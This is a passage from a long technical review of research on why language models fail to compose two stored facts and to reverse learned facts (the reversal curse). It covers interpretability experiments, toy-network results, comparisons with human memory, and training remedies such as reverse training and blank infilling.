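Biran and colleagues suspect that models fail to combine two facts they hold because the first lookup finishes too late, leaving only layers that don't store the second fact. The timing gives this some support. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first lookup, appeared at about layer 9 when the model went on to answer correctly and about layer 12 when it didn't. It also appeared later in failures in three of the five other models, though the difference was tiny in one of them. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

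Back-patching provided stronger evidence by letting the models use their early layers a second time. The procedure copies the internal state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, and the computation continues from there. The models received no new training and were not told the bridge entity. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

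These percentages are upper bounds. The researchers counted a question as corrected if any choice of layers led to the right answer, and a 32-layer model offers nearly 500 choices. With that many attempts, some successes may be luck, and nobody could pick the right layers without already knowing the answer. Biran and colleagues say the method isn't a practical way to answer questions. But the results suggest that many failures come from where a fact is stored and when the model needs it, since the weights already contain the necessary information. The method leaves at least a third of the failures in every model uncorrected.

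The mismatch between outputs and inputs might explain why Balesni and colleagues saw no improvement when they stored the facts in the right order, which late lookups alone would not explain. Their model learned each birthplace from text that contained the person's name, so it may have been able to retrieve even a birthplace stored in the upper layers only from a state that started from that name.

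### Facts practised in one position only

The clearest test of these explanations uses a network small enough to train from scratch. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, all arbitrary symbols, and linked them in 40,000 facts, with each entity the subject of 20. A two-hop question consists of three symbols, one for an entity and two for relations, and the network must name the entity they lead to.

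The network trained on all 40,000 facts individually. Of these, 38,000 also appeared as parts of 273,600 two-hop training questions. Call these facts practised, and call the other 2,000 isolated, because the network learned them only on their own. Zhang and colleagues then tested an ordinary eight-layer transformer on new two-hop questions of four types:

| First hop | Second hop | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
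| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near zero |

The network answered direct questions about the isolated facts almost perfectly, and it could use most of them as the first step of an inference. It couldn't use them as the second step, even after 3.5 million rounds of training. This failure depends on the individual fact rather than the bridge entity. An entity had on average 19 practised facts and one isolated fact, and the network could typically use it as a bridge to the practised facts but not to the isolated one.

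This matches the results with invented people well. In the question about Nadia's favourite language, the first hop was an isolated fact and the second was a real fact that the model had probably used in many contexts, and the model often succeeded. The held-out questions about Russ and Hay joined two isolated facts, and the models failed completely. If the parallel holds, a model should also fail when the first hop is familiar and the second is newly taught, a combination that Balesni and colleagues didn't try.

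The symbolic design comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). Grokking is when a network starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. Zhang and colleagues saw it happen in stages. Their network first memorised the two-hop training questions, much later began to combine practised facts in new pairs, and later still began to use isolated facts as first hops.

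Grokking depends on having many examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, the networks in the 2024 work generalised only when training contained more than about 5.4 two-hop questions per practised fact, so they used 7.2. Balesni and colleagues had 450 two-hop questions for 900 facts, a ratio of 0.5, which may be why their models learned so little from the worked examples. But more examples might not have helped with the held-out questions, because the symbolic network failed on pairs of isolated facts even at the higher ratio.

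### What the upper layers learn

To find out why the second position was so difficult, Zhang and colleagues first located the bridge entity inside the network. They used the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the internal state at an earlier layer to show which token the network would predict if the computation stopped there. By layer 5, the state at the first relation strongly predicted the bridge entity. After layer 5, the answer began to emerge at the second relation. Early in training, before the network could generalise, the answer became probable without any clear bridge entity, as one would expect if the network had memorised the answers.

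The researchers then tested whether the network represents a bridge entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. Suppose two different facts both lead to entity 803. While the network was answering a two-hop question, the researchers replaced the layer 5 state produced by one fact with the state produced by the other. If the network has a common representation of entity 803, it should still answer correctly. Early in training it usually didn't. Success with states from practised facts rose at the same time as accuracy on new pairs of practised facts. Success with states from isolated facts rose later, along with accuracy on questions that begin with an isolated fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered performance, so the network was using the state.

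The first hop therefore works for both kinds of fact, and the problem must be in the second. Zhang and colleagues suspected that learning a fact on its own teaches the upper layers almost nothing about it. In a one-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which leaves the second lookup to the upper layers. They can do this lookup for practised facts because they were trained on two-hop questions that used those facts. For isolated facts, they have only learned to pass on an answer that the lower layers had already found.

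To check this, they first fitted a linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix) from the state at each layer to the state at the last layer. On one-hop questions, the map from layer 5 was almost exact, so layers 6 to 8 did little more than convert the format. The fit was clearly worse on two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers were doing something more complicated there. A linear fit can't identify what that is, so they also blocked attention in three layers at a time. Blocking it in layers 6 to 8 had only a minor effect on one-hop questions but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking it in the lower layers hurt one-hop accuracy much more than two-hop accuracy.

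The best evidence that the fault lies in layers 6 to 8 is that training only those layers on the isolated facts substantially raised accuracy on questions with an isolated second hop. The training presented the facts as the internal states that those layers would receive in the middle of a two-hop question, instead of as ordinary symbols. It included no two-hop questions about isolated facts.

In this network, "too late" and "wrong form" describe two parts of the same problem. The lower layers store the isolated fact but have already run by the time the bridge entity appears, and the upper layers have never learned the fact in a form they could apply to that entity. An ordinary transformer effectively has to learn a fact twice to use it in both positions.

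### A network that runs its layers twice

If the problem is that the model must learn each fact twice, a network that uses the same layers for both lookups should avoid it. Zhang and colleagues built one by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the internal states from the first pass go through the same four layers again. Anything these layers learn about a fact is then available for the second lookup, as long as the first pass represents the bridge entity in a form they can use.

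After training, the looped network represented the bridge entity at layer 5 much as it represented the same entity at layer 1, where it enters as an ordinary symbol. The researchers compared the two states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in the ordinary one. This is the closest available approximation to a direct measurement of the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues had proposed.

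The looped network scored 97% on questions with a practised first hop and an isolated second hop, and 84% on questions that joined two isolated facts. However, an appendix to the same study gives a score of about 60% for two isolated facts, and a version with a more modern architecture reached only 54%. On facts about real people from Wikidata, written in ordinary language, the two architectures scored 66% and 62%. Writing the bridge entity down remains more reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on written-out bridge entities brought accuracy on pairs of isolated facts to nearly 100%.

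It's also unclear how far findings from networks trained on arbitrary symbols apply to language models. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) points out that controlled studies of two-hop questions, including the grokking work, correct the network only for errors in its answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token of a text. Findings from one kind of training may not hold under the other. The same paper builds looped networks that generalise to new cases under language-model training by passing the bridge entity to the second run as an input token. This makes the explanation more likely to apply to language models, though these are still small networks built for the purpose.

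### Answers without a visible bridge entity

Models don't always seem to answer two-step questions by finding the bridge entity and then looking up a fact about it. Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on a range of two-step tasks, using only questions where the model could answer each step separately. When the model had to give the Spanish translation of a word's opposite, the opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. But the birth year of a film's director appeared with no detectable trace of the director.

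In most examples, the intermediate entity was either clearly present or nearly absent, with 82% scoring below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly it showed up. The model's accuracy on a task was only weakly related to the route it used (r² = 0.22). A better predictor of the route was how well a single shift in the model's vector space led from a task's inputs to its answers. The researchers estimated one such shift per task from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better it fitted, the less sign there was of an intermediate entity (r² = 0.65), and other models gave similar results. So for tasks like the film one, the model may have learned "birth year of the film's director" as a single relation.

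The logit lens only detects information in a form close to the model's output vocabulary, so the director could have played a part without leaving a trace it can detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results from a version of Patchscopes and from an intervention on the internal states, which makes this less likely. Their prompts may also have encouraged the direct route. To avoid pushing the model towards working in steps, they gave it ten films paired with years and then a new film, without mentioning directors, whereas Biran and colleagues spelled out both relations in words.

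Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that models depart from the step-by-step picture in a different way. They ran Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with questions of up to four hops. If a model works through a chain in order, each bridge entity should become readable before the entities that depend on it. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable, on average, by layer 4.2 at the last token, while the first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6 at the question's subject.

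They saw no inversion on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues on these questions, which matter most here. The inversion grew with the number of hops, which is a good reason not to assume that longer chains work the same way.

Liu and colleagues interpret the early answers as a kind of intuition. On their account, the early layers retrieve many facts that the question's wording makes likely, including some from the end of the chain, and attention in the later layers picks out the relevant ones. Some of these early answers may be little more than good guesses. For example, a question that ends by asking for a continent may make "Europe" a likely answer before the model has identified any country. To test whether the early signals affect the final answer, the researchers corrupted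 the models' internal states at various points. In GPT-J, the weaker model, corrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than corrupting them at the subject. Corrupting the early layers at the end of the question did much less damage in Llama 3 8B. Weaker models may therefore rely more on early associations, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Their account also gives a different reason for failure, which is that the model recalls a fact less well in the middle of a long question than when asked for it directly. When a model knew every single fact but missed the combined question, the later entities in the chain were harder to read from its early layers, and the final answer often failed to stand out in the later ones. This explanation fits the finding that isolated facts fail in second position, but it doesn't require the model to look facts up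 in a strict order.

### Having a fact and being able to build on it

Only the step-by-step route resembles drawing a consequence from two beliefs, so a correct two-hop answer is weaker evidence of inference when the model could have reached it by the direct route. A model that has learned directors' birth years as a property of their films will do well when asked for those years, but this doesn't help it with the next fact it learns about a director. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect the step-by-step route to generalise better to such facts, but they didn't test this.

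When models do work in steps, their success depends on how they acquired the facts. Under deductive closure this shouldn't matter, because Cn(B) depends only on which sentences are in B. Two facts that a model recalls equally well should be equally good premises. But in the symbolic network, a practised fact and an isolated one gave the same near-perfect one-hop answers and opposite results as second hops. Llama 3 8B shows something similar. It recalled the invented birthplaces even more reliably than the real facts about things like Scala, yet it could build only on the real ones.

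The same idea might explain why the models that Yang and colleagues tested did well when the bridge was a country and badly when it was a year. People constantly write about a country without naming it, as in "the capital of her home country", so a model is often trained to retrieve facts about countries from descriptions. Hardly anyone writes about years this way, for example by mentioning who won a prize in the year a novelist was born. Nobody has tested this explanation, and countries also differ from years in other ways, such as being fewer in number.

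Asking a model for a fact directly is therefore not enough to test whether the model will use it. Asking for the fact through a description is more informative. In the symbolic network, facts that had served as second hops in training also worked, in over 80% of cases, after first hops that the network had never combined with anything. If large models behave similarly, a model that can name the capital of one novelist's home country can probably do the same for a novelist it has only just learned about. This result gives no reason to expect the same of a fact that has only appeared in training on its own, such as one that a company adds by fine-tuning.

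## The reversal curse: what the experiments showed

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models could not reverse facts they had just learned, though this should be easier than answering a two-hop question, since it takes one premise instead of two. They tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 1, so their percentages describe 2023 systems that newer models have long since replaced.

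### Invented celebrities

For their synthetic facts, the researchers had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a description meant to fit only one person. They wrote the facts in different orders:

- 30 facts always had the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'".
- 30 others always had the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne".
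- 30 more appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers didn't test the models on these. They included them to show the models that such facts can come either way round.

Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short documents in total. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on them, the researchers asked about each fact in ten new wordings. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

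| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict scoring, since the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

The form of the questions can't explain the zeros. GPT-3 could usually say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but not who directed "A Journey Through Time". Both questions give a description and ask for a name, and the only relevant difference is whether the name or the description came first in the training sentences.

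A model that scores zero may still have learned something, because training might make the right name more probable without making it the most probable answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore gave the model the description from a name-first fact and compared the probability of the correct name with that of another name picked at random from the training set. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. With only 30 facts, the test could have missed a small benefit, but the results gave no hint of one, since the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs.

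The researchers tried to improve the results by varying the training settings, switching to Llama 1, and building a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each fact. The models still failed on reversed questions, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

### The same sentence in the prompt

GPT-3 could, however, answer questions in the reverse order when the fact was in the prompt. Each prompt gave three worked examples, then a sentence such as the one about Daphne Barrington, then the reversed question. All four sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% on both name-first and description-first sentences, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% on description-first ones.

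This control is a weaker test of logical ability than it looks, because a model can get full marks by copying the name or description from the last sentence before the question. It does show that the models understood the question and could produce the answer, so the failure concerns only facts in the weights.

### Real parents and their children

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in ordinary training. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

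The 79% is a share of all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs that GPT-4 had already supplied. Its forward score on those pairs was 100% by construction, so it failed to reverse about two-thirds of the facts it had stated.

The researchers asked each reversed question ten times and generously counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. But the scoring was also harsh, because the question asked for any child of the parent. If GPT-4 named a celebrity's less famous brother all ten times, it failed the test despite answering correctly.

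Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative, mainly because they didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on. They suspect that its training text rarely put the parent before the celebrity, in which case the failures are examples of the reversal curse. They also considered that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. Llama 1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child, which makes this explanation less likely. A parent's name may also just be a poor cue. Few texts mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and many celebrities have parents who share their names with thousands of other people.

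### Reversed instructions

The third experiment used 1,100 invented question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". One version of the training data contained instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other used the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the models could learn how the instructions worked. The researchers tested the models on the other 100.

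Llama 1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly when the instructions had put the question before the answer, but less than 7% when the answer came first. Berglund and colleagues attribute even these correct answers to chance, since a model can sometimes guess which of the answers it has learned suits a question.

This experiment has had less attention than the celebrity one, but in one respect it's the cleanest of the three. The models learned to obey one wording of an instruction but not the other. Since the two wordings mean exactly the same thing, nobody can object that one doesn't follow from the other.

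### Evidence from other methods

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand artificial sentences is an unusual way to teach it a fact, and it might produce unusual failures. To avoid this problem, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. For half of the people, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained the models to answer reversed questions, which give some of these details and ask for the name. They then asked the same questions about the other half, whose biographies the models had also read.

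Accuracy was near zero even on the easiest task, in which the question supplied all six details and asked only for a first name. It was also near zero when the training data had five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. Accuracy improved only when the researchers put some of the details before the name in the training data, which meant the question was no longer reversed. The models were trained on tens of thousands of correct answers to reversed questions, so misunderstanding the task can't explain their failure.

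Allen-Zhu and Li go beyond their evidence when they conclude that such models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". They showed that a model doesn't produce a name from a description if the name came first in every training text about that person. They also report that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%. They offer this as an illustration and concede that searching memory in reverse is hard for people too.

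GPT-4 could get around the problem for the Bible by writing down a verse's number, subtracting one, and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because Bible texts online have verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model was trained to go from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined the question through the training data in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates, without retraining the model, how much its probability for a given answer would change if a particular text were added to its training. They found that the most influential texts for completing "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name.

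To test this, they made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and phrased it in many ways. Sentences that put the office before the name strongly influenced the model's probability of answering "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences that put the name first had much less influence, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the office from the sentence. That influence therefore came not from the fact itself but from the presence of the string "Zorald Pfaff", which made the string slightly more probable as an answer.

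Translation showed the same pattern. Texts in which an English sentence came before its Mandarin translation had far more influence on translating English into Mandarin than the same texts with the languages swapped. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to facts about people. The method's main weakness is that it estimates small changes around the finished model, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss slower or more complicated learning. Berglund and colleagues measured actual learning, though from artificial data. The two methods agree despite having different weaknesses.

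### Does the reversed sentence follow?

"A is B" reverses only where "is" expresses identity, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". "Daphne Barrington is a director" is a predication, which only attributes a property to her. If F stands for the property and a for the person, a common analysis, due to Bertrand Russell, distinguishes the two like this:

- "a is an F" means F(a).
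- "a is the F" means F(a) ∧ ∀x(F(x) → x = a). In words, a has the property, and anything that has it is a.

"The F is a" has the same analysis as "a is the F", so each implies the other. F(a) alone doesn't imply that a is the only F, so a model that has learned only F(a) would be right not to reverse it.

The experiment on invented celebrities mostly escapes this objection, since its descriptions begin with "the" and the researchers intended each to fit one person. A few are debatable, such as the hero who saved countless lives in an earthquake, since an earthquake can have several heroes. But even learning a description that fits many people should have some effect in reverse. If Tereshkova was a cosmonaut, her name is a correct answer to a request to name a cosmonaut, and a random name probably isn't. A model that had learned this much should have given the correct name a higher probability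 than a random one, but GPT-3 didn't.

The objection has more force against the experiment on parents. What GPT-4 knew was

mother(Cruise) = Pfeiffer.

Symmetry turns this into Pfeiffer = mother(Cruise), which still describes Pfeiffer in terms of her son. Naming Cruise as her child also requires the converse relation, given by the rule that if y is the mother of x, then x is a child of y. Calling him "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" further requires the fact that he is male, and the phrase may also suggest that she has no other sons. Any competent speaker takes these steps easily, so GPT-4's failure is still surprising. But it isn't a case of accepting a = b while missing b = a, and it violates a principle that covers only logically equivalent sentences only if the rule about mothers and children counts as part of the logic.

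The biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are similar. As they point out, "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996" doesn't imply that she is the only person born that day. But a model that could search its facts would sometimes find the right person, and theirs almost never did.

### Unequal probabilities

Another objection is that a coherent forecaster can be much more confident in one direction than in the other. Many things can follow "Valentina Tereshkova was", such as her birthplace or profession, so the forecaster might give "the first woman in space" a probability of only 5%. After "The first woman in space was", the forecaster should give her name a probability close to 100%. The probability of B given A and the probability of A given B are different quantities, so a difference between the two directions proves little by itself.

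The comparison with random names answers this objection. Let d be a description, n the correct name and r another name from the training set. Bayes' theorem gives

P(n | d) / P(r | d) = [P(d | n) / P(d | r)] × [P(n) / P(r)].

Both names appeared about equally often in training, so the last factor is close to 1. If training has made the description a thousand times more probable after the correct name than after the other one, the correct name should be about a thousand times more probable than the other after the description. In the experiments, the two names were about equally probable.

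This calculation assumes a single set of probabilities about who did what, but a language model assigns probabilities to texts. "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "The director is Daphne Barrington" are different texts, and a writer could always use one and never the other. So GPT-3's predictions don't strictly contradict each other if they are only predictions about what people will write.

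Berglund and colleagues reasonably reply that people do write both orders. Someone who writes "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" will often later write "the first woman in space was Tereshkova", sometimes in the same article. A model that had learned this pattern would assign the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original. They therefore describe the curse as a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model hasn't learned from its training data how to learn from new data.

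They also say that describing the curse as failed deduction is a simplification. A model learns to predict what people would write, not what is true, so it might have inferred the reversed fact without stating it. There is little reason to think GPT-3 did this, though, because it readily answered the same kinds of question with names when it had learned the facts with the description first.

### When the answer is among the options

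Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that a model's success depends heavily on how one asks. They fine-tuned chat models on the same invented celebrities, leaving out the group that appeared in both orders. They then asked open questions and also multiple-choice questions with four options, with the wrong options taken from facts in the same group. Llama 3 8B scored as follows:

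| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | the name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | the description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | the name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | the description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The scores for open questions measure how many of the expected words appear in the answer. The scores for multiple-choice questions are the percentage answered correctly, and guessing would give 25%. The five other models with 7 or 13 billion weights gave similar results, as did two with 70 billion.

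On the open questions, the model showed the usual reversal curse and almost never came up with the name of the director of "A Journey Through Time". When given options, it could usually pick her out. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that models can understand that the name and the description belong to the same person. An explanation that requires less of the model is that the options let it work forwards. With the name "Daphne Barrington" in the prompt, the model can recall what she directed and check whether it matches the question, so it never has to recall her name from the film.

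The results for description-first facts are stranger. The model could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but did little better than guessing when it had to pick his name from four options.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. One model, asked about "Abyssal Melodies", wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him, although it had learned that the composer was Uriah Hawthorne. It had apparently started from a name in the options and tried to recall a description, a direction it had never practised. Attention measurements in two Llama 2 models also showed that names affected the choice more than descriptions did in the middle and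 later layers. The original chat models showed the same bias with real celebrities, so it is not just a product of the invented data.

These results make it harder to say what the models believe. When tested with open questions, Llama 3 8B appears to know who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but not who directed "A Journey Through Time". When tested with multiple choice, it shows the opposite pattern. A model trained on "A is B" has stored something that connects A and B, but whether it can use the connection depends on which of them the prompt contains and where the model starts its recall. It is therefore too simple to say that the model lacks the belief that B is A.

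### How people compare

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Most of us recite the alphabet more slowly from the end, and Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people recalled material less well in reverse order. One of these, by Li and Lewandowsky in 1995, found that changing the material's visual and spatial features affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two may use different mechanisms. But reciting a sequence backwards is a different task from answering a question about Tereshkova. Berglund and colleagues also know of no human effect as extreme as the one in GPT-3.

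Word pairs are a closer comparison. In *Cling together, swing together?*, a study mainly about another kind of memory, 130 people learned to associate the names Max and Ron with the adjectives "neat" and "calm". Given a name, 58% and 61% picked the right adjective, significantly better than 50%. Given an adjective, 55% and 57% picked the right name, which was not significantly better than 50%.

This is probably not a reversal curse, though it looks like a small one. The directions differ by only a few points, and a result that narrowly misses significance isn't evidence of no memory. Participants could also answer that they didn't know, so 50% is too high a baseline for guessing. Given "calm", 57% chose the right name, 25% chose the wrong one and 18% said they didn't know. Most of those who gave an answer had clearly remembered the pair.

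Psychologists have long debated whether people automatically learn associations in both directions. Experiments on people have usually found this effect, called associative symmetry. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, describe a recent challenge from Chartier and Fagot, who reviewed 37 of these experiments. Nearly all had either shown the two items on screen together, which could teach both directions at once, or used instructions that hinted at a two-way connection.

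Navarro and Wasserman designed a test without these problems. On each trial, people saw a picture, chose which of two others went with it, and then learned whether they were right. The pairings ran in one direction only. For example, when a certain object came first, the right answer was a certain colour pattern, but when that pattern came first, the right answer was a different object and the original one was wrong. People who learned only what they were taught would choose the original object no more often than any other wrong answer.

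The participants were more tempted by a wrong option when it was the reverse of a pairing they had learned. In a group of 20 people who saw only one-way pairings, accuracy was 54% when the wrong option was a reversed pairing and 71% when it wasn't. In another group of 20, the first picture disappeared a second before the options appeared, so the items were never on screen together, and accuracy was 58% and 75%. Of the 40 people, 37 did worse when the wrong option was a reversed pairing.

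The samples were small and the material was pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how people learn facts from sentences. People also had an advantage over GPT-3, because every picture appeared equally often as the cue and as an option, whereas Daphne Barrington's name always came before her description. This may matter, because animals seem to need that kind of help. Monkeys, baboons and pigeons have mostly failed tests of symmetry, but some pigeons passed after they had also learned to match each picture with itself. One theory is that pigeons treat a picture as one thing when it is the cue and another when it is an option. Balesni and colleagues suspect a similar mismatch between outputs and inputs in language models.

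Training GPT-3 on a fact in one direction had no measurable effect on its performance in the other direction, while people reversed the pairings even after repeated feedback that this was wrong. But their reversals were mistakes, since the one-way pairings didn't imply the reverse. People may be good at reversing "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" partly because they tend to reverse associations of every kind, including those where the reverse doesn't logically follow.

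## Why reversal fails and which changes to training remove it

Language models train by predicting each word from the words before it, so they learn facts in the order they are written. The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" teaches a model to produce the film from the name, but not the name from the film, because the name comes first and the model has to predict it without the film as context.

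Soon after the first experiments, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the failure comes from the training objective. If names always come before descriptions in the training text, training raises P(description | name) but does nothing to make P(name | description) accurate. Bayes' theorem relates the two probabilities, but only the first appears in the objective, and nothing forces the model's estimates to satisfy the theorem.

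### A memory that works in one direction

A toy memory makes the asymmetry easy to see. Let the vectors a and b stand for the name and the film. Both have length 1 and they are orthogonal, so aᵀa = bᵀb = 1 and aᵀb = 0. The memory is a matrix M, and looking up x means computing Mx. To store the link from a to b, set

M = b aᵀ.

Then

M a = b (aᵀa) = b
M b = b (aᵀb) = 0.

The matrix M retrieves the film from the name but retrieves nothing from the film. Gradient descent, the standard training method, produces this matrix. For the error ½‖Ma − b‖², the gradient is (Ma − b)aᵀ, so one step of size 1 from M = 0 gives M = b aᵀ. Further training on this fact also adds some vector times aᵀ, so it only changes what M retrieves from a.

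The matrix M contains the information needed for the reverse lookup, since its transpose, a bᵀ, turns b into a. But the memory only computes Mx. *DiffER* (2026) describes the feed-forward layers of transformers as one-way memories of this kind, in which the stored value doesn't retrieve its key.

The toy memory also has a compositionality gap. If it stores a second link, from b to a third vector c orthogonal to a and b, then M = b aᵀ + c bᵀ. Looking up a gives b, and getting c takes a second lookup.

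Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved versions of both failures for simple models trained by gradient descent. For reversal, they scored how well y follows x as xᵀΘy, where x and y are vectors and Θ is the matrix that training adjusts. The training data included many pairs in both orders and one pair in the forward order only. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the training error can become arbitrarily small while the error on the missing reverse stays large. The other pairs don't help, because each pair effectively has its own entries in Θ. A symmetric training objective would fill in both entries, but they point out that it would also teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

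### What forward-only training leaves out

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a sharper result about a one-layer transformer that receives an entity and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and has to name the other entity. The model trains on at least two such facts, all in the forward direction, from an entity a to an entity b. In the long run, when asked a reversed question about some b, it gives the correct a exactly the same score as every other a.

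The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Attention is fixed and gives the entity and the relation equal weight. Training only changes the matrices that turn them into an answer.
- The entities have orthogonal vectors, and the vector for the reverse relation is exactly minus the vector for the forward one.
- The hidden layer is wide enough, training takes small steps and gets the error low enough, and the optimisation problem that describes the end of training has a single solution.

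Real transformers violate most of these strong assumptions. But the one about relations makes the task easier, because it builds in the knowledge that "wife" is the reverse of "husband". The model still fails because no b appears as an input during training, so it never learns which a to retrieve for a given b. The reverse relation affects the output, but it favours every a equally. This matches Berglund and colleagues' finding that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

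*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models can learn an inverse relation and still fail to use it. It reports an experiment on small models trained from scratch on invented families. With enough varied examples, the models learned that "A is the father of B" implies "B is the son of A". When the prompt contained the first sentence, they completed the second correctly about 95% of the time, even for people who were not in the training data.

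They also tested facts stored in the weights. After training on "A is the father of B", some models could answer who the son of A is more than 95% of the time, although no training text called B a son. This question changes the relation but still goes from A to B. When the question started from B, accuracy fell substantially. The 95% is limited evidence of logical inference, because some of these models failed almost completely on new people introduced in the prompt and may have just named whoever they associated with A. But the drop shows that the direction of retrieval matters, apart from any change in the relation.

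### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing direction. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. For example, "Cruise was born […] to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes, roughly, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to […] born was Cruise". The model learns the reversed text as a second language, so it doesn't start writing backwards.

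Names have to stay intact when the training text is reversed. Golovneva and colleagues tested this on artificial facts, half of which appeared in both directions in the training data. After ordinary training, the model scored 0% on the missing reverses. Reversing the text word by word raised this to 96% for two-word names but only 2% for five-word names, because the model learned to produce long names backwards. Reversing the text but keeping each name in its normal order gave 100% for names of every length. Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order worked about as well, as long as a segment could hold a whole name.

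They also tried the method in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. A model with 1.4 billion weights was trained on a trillion tokens in both directions. Given a celebrity's parent, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary text. The method helped, but it was far from removing the failure. It also lowered the average score on standard benchmarks modestly, to 47.6 from the ordinary model's 49.4.

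The improvement from reverse training can be narrow, as results on the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show. After reverse training with names kept whole, a model given all six details about a person produced the full name 99% of the time. With three details it did so 88% of the time, and with only the birth date it never did. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, so the model learned to produce it from several details together.

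### Predicting from both sides

The other main approach keeps the text the same and changes what the model has to predict. In blank infilling, the model is given a sentence with a gap and fills it using the words on both sides. If the gap replaces the name, the model has to produce the name from the description, even though the name comes before the description in the sentence.

Lv and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on GLM, a family of models that supports both. They also adapted Llama models, which normally use only earlier words, with a method called BICO. During fine-tuning, BICO lets the model use later words too and hides 15% of the tokens for it to recover. About half of the training steps still use ordinary next-word prediction, and at test time the model uses only earlier words, as usual.

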